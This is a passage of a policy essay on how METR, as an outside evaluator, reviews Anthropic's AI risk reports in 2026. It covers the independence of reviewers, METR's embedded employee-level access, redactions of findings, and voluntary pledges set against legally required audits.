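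### Would a rubber stamp have written this?

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews. An independent reviewer who agreed with such reports nine times out of ten would agree three times in a row about 73% of the time, so three agreements barely distinguish such a reviewer from one who approves everything.

The criticisms are better evidence of independence. A company would hardly have asked for a published statement that it had miscounted its own survey and failed to support its conclusion, though it might welcome a few mild complaints that make the approval look more impressive. Anthropic also gave METR more access afterwards. The reviews corrected at least two errors that outsiders couldn't have found, and they gave the public an informed opinion on the redactions. People learned far less about the model that OpenAI shelved.

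The most serious problem is that Anthropic chose its reviewer. If two of ten qualified evaluators are easily satisfied, a company that wants an easy review can invite one of those two, and the public will never hear from the other eight. Anthropic can fairly reply that it chose METR, which wasn't easily satisfied. But this depends on the company's good behaviour, and people who need protection from a careless developer can't rely on that developer to choose a strict reviewer.

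Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors, may request an outside review of a risk report. This power could make the decision to seek a review less dependent on management. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. He also found it odd that this report left cyber risks out of its core list of dangers. A reviewer asked only whether a report's arguments are sound may have little to say about a danger the report leaves out.

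### Six desks at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and to publish evidence and conclusions when Anthropic can't publish the underlying information.

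Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can no longer veto their findings. It can still require certain narrow kinds of redaction, but METR may publicly question the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

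Only METR has these terms so far. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access. SecureBio is on the lowest, where evaluators study narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators on the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, whose independence is more obviously in question. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Other business with a company can tempt an evaluator to overlook problems there, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant business of this kind with the companies they assess.

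Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people will struggle even to keep up with the documents. John Strand, of another security firm, calls the arrangement the best news he has seen all week. Krell is probably right about the workload, but the bigger difference is that a bank can't tell its regulator to leave.

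### More access, more redactions

Two further reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came out that autumn. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published on 20 October and was based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers had started before the new access began, and Anthropic still had a veto. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the company's methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

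The second review drew on much more evidence. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

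METR published a longer study alongside it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. In May, METR had accused Anthropic of neglecting this possibility of acceleration without full automation.

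This time the redactions removed important material. METR said Anthropic had removed some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, and thezvi regretted the loss of its analysis of what might slow progress.

| METR's review of Anthropic | Anthropic's power over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Could check the review before publication | Anthropic changed nothing |
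| March 2026 | Could veto or redact | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
| May 2026 | Could veto or redact | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| October 2026 | Could veto or redact | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after its comments |
| November 2026 | Could redact unpublished information | METR described the redactions that mattered to its conclusions |

METR gained freedom over this period, but readers of the November study saw less of the evidence behind its conclusions than readers of the earlier reviews. This may be hard to avoid, because a reviewer who looks more deeply into a company will find more that is commercially valuable or dangerous to publish. METR was at least able to say that important findings were missing, which warns readers that they can't fully check its reasoning. They have to trust METR more than before, but they also have better reasons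 to.

Companies also have to trust outside reviewers to keep their information secure. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a company that has just given six outsiders access to its internal files will want to be sure of that.

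### Could a company say no?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord covers more companies than METR's Frontier Risk Report did, but it is voluntary. Tom's Guide points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

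A public pledge has some value, because a company that breaks it will have to explain itself to customers and perhaps to Congress. But the company will be under the most pressure to break it when an evaluator is about to report something that would cost the company money. If the company only delays an auditor's access until after a launch, it might not seem to have broken the pledge.

Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, which is a firmer basis for outside review than a voluntary agreement. A developer can't withdraw from a legally required audit because it disliked the auditor's last report. The auditor also has a mandate from the legislature, not just from the company under review. METR's work at Anthropic, however good, has never had such an outside mandate.

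Whether a legally required audit is better than an invited one depends on its terms. If the developer can hire and dismiss its own auditor, it can still look for one who is easily satisfied. An auditor with a legal right to a risk report, but not to the survey answers behind it, could miss the mistake that METR missed in March. And if the developer only has to publish the audit, it can keep selling the model even if the auditor finds, as METR did in May, that the evidence doesn't support the company's conclusion.
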